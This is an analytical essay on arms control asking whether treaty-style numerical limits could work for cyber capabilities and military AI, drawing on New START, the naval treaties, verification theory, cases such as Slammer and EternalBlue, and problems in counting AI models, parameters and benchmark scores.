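# Why numerical limits fail for cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence, and what can replace them

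## What a numerical arms limit needs in order to work

In arms control, states agree to limit their own weapons, or how they use them, usually because a rival accepts the same limits. Its best-known form is the numerical limit, or quota, which caps how many units of a defined item, such as warheads or battleships, each party to a treaty may have. Governments and scholars are now asking whether anything similar could restrain cyber capabilities (the people, tools, knowledge and access that let a state spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems) or the military use of artificial intelligence. Both rely on software, which costs almost nothing to copy. The nuclear and naval treaties of the past century provide the best evidence of what a numerical limit needs in order to work.

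States have sought such treaties for mixed reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) sorts these into disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and finds them combined in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Saving money is another reason. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and ask why rivals so seldom agree to spend less.

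### Quantity, features and conduct

A restraint can apply to the quantity of a weapon, to its features, or to what a state does with it. A ceiling of 700 missiles and bombers limits quantity. A cap on the range of a missile or the calibre of a ship's guns limits features. The 1925 Geneva Protocol restrained conduct by prohibiting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but it left states free to own them.

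Each kind of limit calls for different evidence. To check a ceiling, a state must know its rival's total, or at least be confident that its count isn't missing anything large. Under a ban on a feature, one sighting proves a breach, as with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But a ban can be harder to police than a ceiling. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because cheating on a total ban shifts the balance of power more. Checking a rule on conduct requires seeing the act or its effects and establishing who was responsible.

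### New START as a working count

The clearest model of a count is New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic (long-range) offensive arms. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. From February 2018 each side had to stay under these ceilings:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
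- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not

Figures like these need a counting rule, an agreed convention on what counts as one unit. For missiles, each re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere, counted as one warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each heavy bomber also counted as one warhead, although it might carry 16 to 20. Neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary figure of one. The parties knowingly accepted a less accurate count so that they could check it.

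They also fixed the moment at which a new weapon began to count. An intercontinental missile counted from the first time it left the factory, a silo once it had a closed door, a submarine's launch tubes from the day the submarine entered the water, and a nuclear bomber from the time its airframe first came out of the assembly building. These are all physical events at large sites of known kinds, where a satellite has some chance of seeing them.

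The parties had a system for verifying the limits, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its commitment. Most of the information came from each side's own satellites and other sensors ("national technical means" in treaty language), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The parties also exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their weapons twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Russia, for instance, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its plant at Votkinsk. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier.

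Each side was also allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places that held only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, which the hosts could cover as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were. By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications.

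Much of New START regulated features and conduct rather than numbers, and without these rules the count would have been much harder to trust. Deployed land-based launchers were allowed only at missile bases. A nuclear-armed bomber had to be distinguishable from a conventional bomber of the same type. Neither side could conceal missiles from the other's satellites at test ranges, or place missiles in silos built for missile-defence interceptors.

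The ceilings lasted for a while after the inspections stopped. The parties paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay under the limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia's stated reasons included British and French nuclear weapons and Western aims in the Ukraine war.

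That left a rough natural experiment in counting without inspectors. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) predicted that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers by national means with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads, and this proved correct. Satellites could not see the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the US State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that no large-scale breach had taken place. According to the research organisation NTI, the State Department could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit in three annual reports in a row.

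In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the ceilings for one more year. The United States did not respond. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the dialogue has no timetable, and that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller.

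### The conditions behind the count

Missiles suit counting so well that it is easy to overlook how much the count takes for granted.

The parties need an agreed definition of the item they are limiting. New START had a protocol of definitions and a list of named missile and bomber types, but these did not cover every new kind of strategic weapon. If one party thought that a new kind was emerging, its remedy was to raise the question in a joint commission. The item must also come in separable units, so that two honest inspectors reach the same total. Even missiles can fail this test, because crews store and move some of them in stages, so the negotiators treated the first stage as the missile.

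The unit also has to roughly track military value, or a party can grow stronger while staying under the ceiling. The bomber rule shows that negotiators can accept some mismatch. The problem is worse when military value lies entirely outside the counted item. The standard example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the total tonnage of the great naval powers' capital ships (their largest warships, chiefly battleships) and aircraft carriers.

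Tonnage was a tolerable measure of a warship's fighting value because a heavier ship can carry more armour and bigger guns. Coe and Vaynman credit the Washington treaty and its successor, the London treaty of 1930, with suppressing competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. But the same powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, and they kept competing in both while spending less on large warships. Compliance with the naval limits was therefore a poor guide to total military strength. This does not prove that the limits moved money from battleships to bombers, since the powers may have wanted the bombers anyway. New START similarly set no limit on missiles held away from their launchers, on warheads in storage, or on replacing old weapons with better ones.

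Units should also be hard to make and hard to hide. If a party can produce a thousand more overnight, the previous day's count is useless. Battleships were close to ideal because they took years to build, mostly in the open. American officials in the 1920s saw the capital ship as "easy to count and difficult to hide", and the British Admiralty expected to learn fairly soon of any battleship or submarine under construction. The Admiralty was not much worried that spies would miss a small excess in tonnage, because they would detect a large one. Missiles are easier to stockpile. New START therefore capped launchers, including empty ones, so that a party with a hidden reserve of missiles would have few places to fire them from.

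Finally, the inspected state must be able to afford what inspectors learn. The covers on the re-entry vehicles were there for that reason.

### What a few inspections can prove

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they visit a sample of sites, and a short calculation gives the odds. Suppose that a treaty covers N sites, that k of them hold a violation, and that inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of different groups of n sites that one can pick from N. Of those groups, C(N−k, n) contain only clean sites. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the inspectors miss every violation, so

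P(at least one violation found) = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

If 5 of 50 sites are in violation, inspecting 10 sites at random gives about a 69% chance of finding at least one violation. A second independent round raises that chance to about 90%.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counted 35 Russian facilities for American inspectors to cover under New START, against around 70 under the earlier START I treaty. If all 18 yearly inspections had gone to different facilities, picked at random from those 35, inspectors would have had a 51% chance of discovering a violation at one facility within the year, and a 77% chance of discovering at least one if there were violations at two. The real odds were more complicated, because the two types of inspection applied to different kinds of site.

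This calculation requires the number of sites, N, to be fixed and known. If the same five violations are spread over 100 sites, the 69% chance of detection drops to about 42%, and over 500 sites it is just under 10%. If nobody knows how many sites there are, the chance can't be calculated, and an unlisted site can't be selected however many inspections the treaty allows. The calculation also assumes that an inspector who reaches a violation will recognise it. If the chance of recognising it is only 50%, the original 69% falls to about 42%. Finally, the violation has to stay in place while the inspectors travel, which a missile silo does but a computer file may not.

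### The trade-off between transparency and security

More inspections would improve those odds, and inspectors cost very little next to weapons. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why states refuse them anyway.

Their model has two states. B may arm in secret. A watches, and can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or war. Without a deal B arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms, and A may then respond, which leaves both worse off. A deal would save these costs, and A can use the saving to reward B for restraint. B keeps its word only if the reward it risks losing is at least as large as its expected profit from cheating. In slightly simplified notation:

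δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here c is the cost of one period of secret effort, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds within the period. G is B's gain from success relative to its position under punishment. S is the saving from the deal, τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the next period relative to the present one. A detects a successful effort at once, so B loses the reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ).

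A state that can arm quickly must be watched much more closely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose G is 10, S is 2, c is 0.2 and there is no discounting. If B's effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the deal holds once A can detect cheating a third of the time. If that chance doubles to 20%, A must detect cheating 87.5% of the time.

A deal therefore needs a minimum of transparency, but there is also a maximum that B will accept. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as the layout of a base or the state of its stores. Past some level of openness, A would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or out-arm B than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and will not open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only when the minimum lies below the maximum. If A's own satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the parties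 don't need inspections and the trade-off doesn't arise.

The naval treaties were deals of the second sort. They had no inspections, and espionage was enough to check compliance. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors on the ground, because states could quickly put civilian factories and conscripts to military use. Britain refused such inspections. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

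The trade-off eased during the INF negotiations. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would have had access to sensitive American plants. A narrower design made a deal possible. It gave inspectors access to a single production facility and used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

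In 1990s Iraq, verifying that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons meant inspecting his palaces and the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. He obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence that he had the weapons.

The theory explains why deals happen and what they cover well. It explains less about why they end, and Russia's stated reasons for suspending New START lie mostly outside it. It also gives little attention to domestic politics, which Vaynman addresses separately in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). According to New Books Network's summary, the book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can create opportunities for agreements between adversaries.

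### Telling military from civilian

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe start from the observation that almost every technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the label alone is little help in predicting whether states can limit a technology. States limited warships, for example, even though similar ships have civilian uses.

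Vaynman and Volpe replace the label with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and build it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version. When distinguishability is poor, a state needs more intrusive monitoring to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and cheap, versatile technologies spread furthest. When integration is deep, an inspector who examines one item learns about many others, so a state can safely allow less monitoring. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of poor distinguishability and deep integration a dead zone, because it can leave no level of inspection that is both intrusive enough to catch cheating and safe to allow.

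| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft, artillery: deals that rely on intelligence or restrict inspectors' access |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites since about 1970: almost no deals |

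The nuclear entry is the surprising one, because most states accept inspectors inside plants that enrich uranium for power stations, even though these plants can also enrich it for bombs. States accept this because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspectors learn about the country's potential to build a bomb but hardly anything about its army.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies in this way and examined how attempts to control them turned out. Of the five in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern is striking, but the scores are coarse (each property is either high or low) and rest on the judgement of the people who proposed the theory. Their claim also assumes that all else is equal, which is rarely true in arms control.

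Long-range rockets are a useful test of the two theories, which explain the same outcome differently. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers in 1964, but by 1972 they had a deal, SALT I. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes that made missiles easier to distinguish from rockets used for space launches. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and similar open pads. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. Both accounts can be right, since better satellites help only if the two kinds of rocket look different.

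If Vaynman and Volpe are right about the rockets, distinguishability is partly a matter of choice, and a treaty can require the parties to create it, as New START did for bombers. Distinguishability can also disappear. In the late 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons but got stuck on spacecraft that could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the Shuttle was not a weapon, but they could not find a way to prove this that they were willing to allow.

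## Whether cyber capabilities can be counted

Anyone drafting a limit on cyber capabilities has to choose something to count. The main candidates are lines of code, finished tools, stored knowledge of software flaws, and the people and money behind them. Each fails at least one of the conditions that made missiles and battleships countable, though they fail different ones.

### Defining a cyber weapon

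American and Soviet negotiators disagreed over whether the Space Shuttle was a weapon, but they agreed on which object they were discussing. Parties negotiating over software would first have to agree on what the object is. *Keep Dreaming* (Burgers and Robinson, 2018) uses Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney's 2012 definition of cyber weapons as computer code that people use, or have designed, to threaten or cause physical, functional or mental harm to structures, systems or living beings.

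This definition depends on intent. It may help a government judge an attack afterwards, but an inspector who opens a file sees only the code. A program that searches a network for weak points is as useful to an administrator who wants to fix them as to an intruder who wants to get in. New START's inspectors did not face this problem because they could count warheads without determining their purpose.

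*Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) examines this and other obstacles. The researchers, from ESMT Berlin, a business school, and the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed the literature and interviewed ten experts from Germany, Switzerland and the United States in December 2021 and January 2022. The study is sometimes dated 2024 because ESMT Berlin publicised it that April in *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024).

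Reinhold's dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), includes the whole study and describes its method. The researchers drew 13 categories from the literature, added six more during the analysis, and sorted passages from the anonymised transcripts into them. More than half of the experts raised the missing definition. One expert denied that cyber weapons exist at all, saying, "It's just a script." The missing definition and the lack of political will came up much more often than the other obstacles.

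Ten interviews can't establish what specialists in general believe, as the researchers acknowledge. Most of the interviewees were political scientists, and all came from the Global North. Some had also written parts of the literature under review, so the agreement between the interviews and the literature is weaker evidence than it looks. No second person coded the transcripts as a check. The most useful part of the study is the reasoning the experts gave for their views.

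Cyber capabilities are hard to count partly because nobody has settled which part of an attack a treaty should cover. It could be the knowledge of a flaw, the code that uses the flaw to break in, or the payload, which does the damage afterwards. Each choice would give a different total. The *Tallinn Manual*, a handbook on how international law applies to cyber operations, compares the effects of an operation with those of physical weapons, but this works only after the operation has taken place. Reinhold has proposed classifying cyber weapons by measurable technical features, but states have not agreed on that scheme or any other.

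A treaty could still stipulate a definition, as New START did by counting each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, provided that the unit is suitable for counting in other respects.

### Lines of code

Lines of code are separable units, so two honest inspectors who agreed on how to treat blank lines and comments would reach the same total. But that total has almost no connection with military value.

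The Slammer worm is an extreme case. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and this one was only 376 bytes, about the length of two or three sentences of plain text. It began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines and caused network outages.

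Slammer did all this without any destructive instructions. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, describes its payload as benign. The volume of traffic caused the disruption. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending some 55 million probes per second, looking for new machines to infect. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had taken 37 minutes to double the number of machines it infected. Slammer was faster partly because it was so small.

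The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has more than 40 million lines of code, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*. Any size limit low enough to cover Slammer would also ban practically all useful software.

If a treaty listed particular dangerous programs, as New START listed missile types, inspectors could miss rewritten versions, because a program's text can change completely while its function stays the same. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a change in detail. Bun is a popular toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Until May 2026, it consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it to another language, Rust, in 11 days.

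He did so by supervising about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude model at a time. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which saw only the changes, looked for mistakes. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the same tests could be run on both versions. On one platform, more than 60,000 tests made about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none removed or skipped. By July the new version had grown to about 780,000 lines, although that figure may include comments.

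Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed, and the new version also fixed some old bugs. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so he has an interest in the port looking successful. But the tests are demanding, and the result was good enough that Anthropic began running its own coding product on the Rust version in June. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

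An inspector with a list of forbidden files or their digital fingerprints would find no matches after such a port. The list would have to describe what each program does. Inspectors can test for that in many practical cases, but mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically.

### Tools

A finished tool is a more natural unit than a line of code, but copies make it hard to count. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, ask how a state could count virtual weapons that nobody can destroy and that their owner can keep regenerating. A state can show that it has destroyed a missile by cutting it up in view of its rival's satellites, but deleting a program proves very little because, as one expert told Reinhold's team, the code has most likely survived on a backup or on the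 internet. A party could also keep copies on servers in a country that never joined the treaty.

Counting copies is therefore pointless, and a treaty would have to count distinct designs. The history of EternalBlue shows how hard even that would be. EternalBlue is an exploit, meaning code or a technique that takes advantage of a software flaw, in this case one in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency reportedly developed it. Microsoft released a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, in March 2017. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

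In May the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking files and demanding payment. In June NotPetya also used it, in an attack that began in Ukraine and destroyed data at companies in many other countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

A country has one fewer missile after a theft, but the United States still had its hacking tools after the Shadow Brokers published copies of them online. An honest American declaration would have listed the same number of tools before and after the leak, even though the number of possible users had grown from a handful to anyone with an internet connection.

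The number of tools is also unclear. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with a second leaked exploit and a way of stealing passwords from a computer's memory. The stolen passwords let it reach some machines that already had the patch. A negotiator could defend counting NotPetya as one tool or as three, and could argue about whether WannaCry, which also used EternalBlue, should count as another.

EternalBlue's owner also couldn't control its value. The tool became less useful each time somebody installed the patch, but two months after the patch came out, enough machines were still exposed for WannaCry to cause havoc. To weight EternalBlue correctly, a counting rule would have had to track whether millions of computer users had installed the patch, whereas a warhead's power doesn't depend on other people's software updates.

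EternalBlue was also unusual in working against so many machines. Borghard and Lonergan point out that attackers often need tools and access specific to one target. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, released its payload only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers. A tool like this may be decisive against one plant but useless everywhere else, and it may stop working when the plant changes its equipment. Two states with ten tools each could therefore have very different capabilities.

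Inspection would make matters worse, because a state would lose an exploit as a weapon by declaring it. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that the exploit works has usually seen enough to copy it or have the flaw patched, and the host can't easily hide the details as it could by covering a re-entry vehicle.

### Stored vulnerabilities

Each exploit depends on a flaw, or vulnerability, and governments keep some of these secret for later use. A flaw is a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it. Zero-days look more like a traditional stockpile than anything else in the field does, since for a long time they were scarce and took skill to find.

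The best historical data come from a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, of more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016. About 40% of them were still unknown to the public. Federal Times reported that the flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years and that the median time to build a working exploit was 22 days. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) adds that developers finished more than 70% of the exploits within a month. Outsiders seldom found the same flaws, and the risk of this in the first 90 days was below 1%, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*.

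Lawfare also warns that the dataset was small and perhaps unusual. RAND measured how often a flaw became public, but a government wants to know how often a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret.

Taken at face value, the old figures describe a stock that someone could in principle have counted. If flaws come to light at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, a state holding 100 of them loses 100 × (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), or about 13, in a year, so a declaration made in January would still be roughly right in December.

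The evidence from 2026 suggests much faster change. Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment that Willison reproduced in April that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. In 2025 it received perhaps ten a week, and worthless AI-generated reports accounted for the increase. Since the start of 2026 it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also getting duplicate reports every day, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

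In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion among open-source security specialists, Greg KH (2026) reported that different groups were finding the same kernel flaw within a few days. Bagnall (2026), who develops the file-sharing software Samba, estimated in the same discussion that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, has complained about duplicates too. AI models are also finding flaws that people had overlooked for decades. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

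This evidence doesn't measure a government's secret stock of software flaws. People who run similar AI tools on the same public code will naturally find the same bugs, and an intelligence service may hold flaws that those tools miss. Samba's one third and RAND's 1% measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, a service that relies on a flaw in widely used open-source software now has good reason to expect that others will find it too.

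If the average life of a stored flaw fell to six months (an invented figure), the state with 100 flaws would lose about 86 of them within a year unless it found more. Inspectors who counted its stock on a given day would then learn little about its strength, which would depend on how fast it could replace lost flaws. Building an exploit, which took 22 days by RAND's figure, was already much faster than building a battleship. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, such speed calls for much closer monitoring.

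Burgers and Robinson argued in 2018 that patches, rather than original research, were the richest source of exploits, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker repaired. Bagnall writes that AI models have made this easier. If a state gives up a flaw under a treaty, others could therefore use the patch to turn that flaw into a weapon against anyone who has not yet installed it.

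The United States has tried to limit its own stockpile of secret software flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker. Burgers and Robinson write that the Obama administration committed in 2014 to reducing the stockpile through this process, but that documents published by WikiLeaks in 2017 showed the agencies overriding or ignoring it. If they are right, officials struggled to enforce such a rule within their own government, and foreign inspectors would find it even harder.

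Reinhold and several colleagues have designed a cleverer scheme, called ExTRUST. States are afraid to reveal which flaws they hold, so the scheme uses cryptography to let them compare their stocks without showing them to each other. If two states hold the same flaw, both learn that it is no longer exclusive, and they can agree to disclose it. The scheme would find more matches if states discovered the same flaws more often. But a state can leave its best flaws out of the comparison, and the scheme does not limit the flaws that states keep.

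### People and budgets

People are slow to train and cannot be copied like files, so counting them avoids some of the worst problems of counting software. Headcount is also somewhat related to strength. Burgers and Robinson accept that a strategic cyber campaign is beyond the stereotypical teenage hacker.

The connection is loose, however. Private firms with fewer than a dozen employees already make cyber weapons and market them to states, according to Burgers and Robinson. They also cite the "Solar Sunrise" investigation of the 1990s, in which American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into government computers, but the intruders were four teenagers from the United States, Canada and Israel. An expert quoted by Reinhold and colleagues said that a military chemical programme usually needs large facilities and hundreds or thousands of tons of agent, while "on the cyber side it could literally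 be one laptop".

A headcount would also need a rule about whom to include. Attacking and defending a network take largely the same skills, so a cap on everyone with those skills would also limit a country's defences. If the cap covered only people with job titles that refer to offensive operations, the state could change the titles, move the work to an intelligence agency or a contractor, or leave it to nominally independent "patriotic hackers".

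AI is weakening the connection further. Sumner thinks that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. If so, one engineer using Claude did it in 11 days with about a hundredth of the human labour. Bun is not a weapon, and AI is especially well suited to porting code that has a thorough set of tests. But a treaty that capped programmers but not AI agents would limit a shrinking part of the work.

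Measuring cyber capability by spending would put salaries, software and purchased exploits into one unit, but spending is easy to conceal. States fund cyber operations alongside intelligence and ordinary network security, and a state would have to open those accounts to prove that its declaration was complete. Equal ceilings would not buy equal capability, because wages and prices differ between countries. The capability a fixed ceiling could buy would also change from year to year. For example, the AI use behind the Bun port cost about $165,000 at list prices, a small sum for work that would take three experienced engineers a year.

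### Burgers and Robinson's wider case

Burgers and Robinson go beyond the difficulty of counting and conclude that cyber arms control is not a viable policy. They first argue that a state acting alone would bear the costs of enforcement, shut itself out of a lucrative market and drive skilled people abroad, while foreign attackers could still reach it over the internet. It would therefore gain nothing, so any worthwhile control has to be multilateral.

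They think a multilateral agreement fails because cheating is easy. The knowledge needed to make cyber weapons is already public, and only controlling communications in general could stop it from spreading. They cite the American attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption. Opponents published the source code of one banned program as a book, and an enthusiast printed encryption code on a T-shirt.

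Finally, Burgers and Robinson argue that few countries would accept limits on peaceful development, because research into flaws helps defenders as well as attackers and modern economies depend on it. They compare this with civilian nuclear power, which spread nuclear expertise widely and left countries such as Japan able to build a bomb in a short time.

The case against limits on cyber tools is strong for developing or possessing them but weaker for using them, although Burgers and Robinson include use in their definition of arms control. Their main argument against limits on use is that victims cannot reliably establish who attacked them. Reinhold's team disagrees, noting that attribution looked perhaps unsolvable around 2010 but had become a regular practice by the time of the interviews. The encryption example is also limited, since it shows that a government failed to contain published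 knowledge, which is different from failing to punish an attack.

### Judging skill without counting it

Borghard and Lonergan suggest that the technical skill of the people behind cyber operations may be easier to gauge than the size of an arsenal. An intelligence service can study how long a rival's operators stay hidden in a network, whether they write their own exploits, and how well their units work together. From this it can form a reasonable view of whether one state's forces are better than another's.

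Such a judgement helps a government decide whom to worry about and who would need to sign an agreement. But an analyst may be confident that one force is more skilled than another without being able to say by how much, and a treaty cannot cap skill at a level that nobody can state. A state also couldn't reduce its skill to meet a limit the way it can scrap excess launchers, because its operators can't give up what they know.

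The parties would also struggle to settle disputes. Each side would base its assessment on intelligence it wanted to protect, so the accused could deny the charge and there would be no shared data to check it against. Borghard and Lonergan doubt that states could write or enforce limits on skill, particularly because much of it belongs to people outside government. They favour confidence-building measures, which reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting anyone's arsenal. Reinhold's team prefers rules on behaviour and its effects, but accepts that these would need a credible way to establish who was responsible for an attack.

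## Whether AI capability can be measured for a treaty

A limit on AI has a better starting point than a limit on hacking tools, because companies and researchers constantly test AI models and publish numerical results. A treaty could cap the number of models a state has, their size, their scores on a test, or the length of the tasks they can complete.

A treaty would limit AI capability, meaning what an AI system can do given its tools, instructions and computing time. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. The SS-20 missile, which the INF Treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable method for AI,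 and no consensus on how to define, measure or verify a dangerous capability. Diplomats have not settled these questions either. Statements by the United States and China mention "super intelligence" without defining it.

### Models and parameters

A cap on the number of advanced models is hard to apply because it is not always clear what counts as one model. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether to count them as one model or two.

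If the parties counted all versions from one training run as a single model, the ceiling would restrain very little. Unlike a battleship, one model can be used in many places at once, because a state can run as many copies as it has computers for. Sumner had about 64 copies of Claude working at once when he ported Bun. A state could also replace its model with a better one every few months without raising the count.

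Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Anyone with the model's files can count them exactly. As a measure of strength, the parameter count resembles the tonnage of warships, since a larger model can generally do more than a smaller one built the same way.

The number of parameters in a model is an unreliable measure of its capability because developers keep changing how they build models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, so a limit of 100 billion would have banned Gopher but allowed the stronger model. The two took about the same amount of computation to train, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on far more text.

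Some designs also leave the parameter count open to dispute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes. A treaty could specify which figure to use, but developers would then have a strong incentive to improve whatever that figure left out, just as the naval powers could improve their aircraft, which the limits on ships left out.

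### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are closer than parameter counts to what a treaty is meant to limit, because they record what a model did. But each score depends on both the model and its setup, which includes the software that passes it information, the tools it can use and the time it has to reason.

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a solution. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1% at launch.

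In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using them. The adapted setup also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

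The same gap appeared in November with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Other models have made similar jumps without being retrained. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company raised the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by retaining its reasoning and compressing its conversations. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands setup and 30.16% without it.

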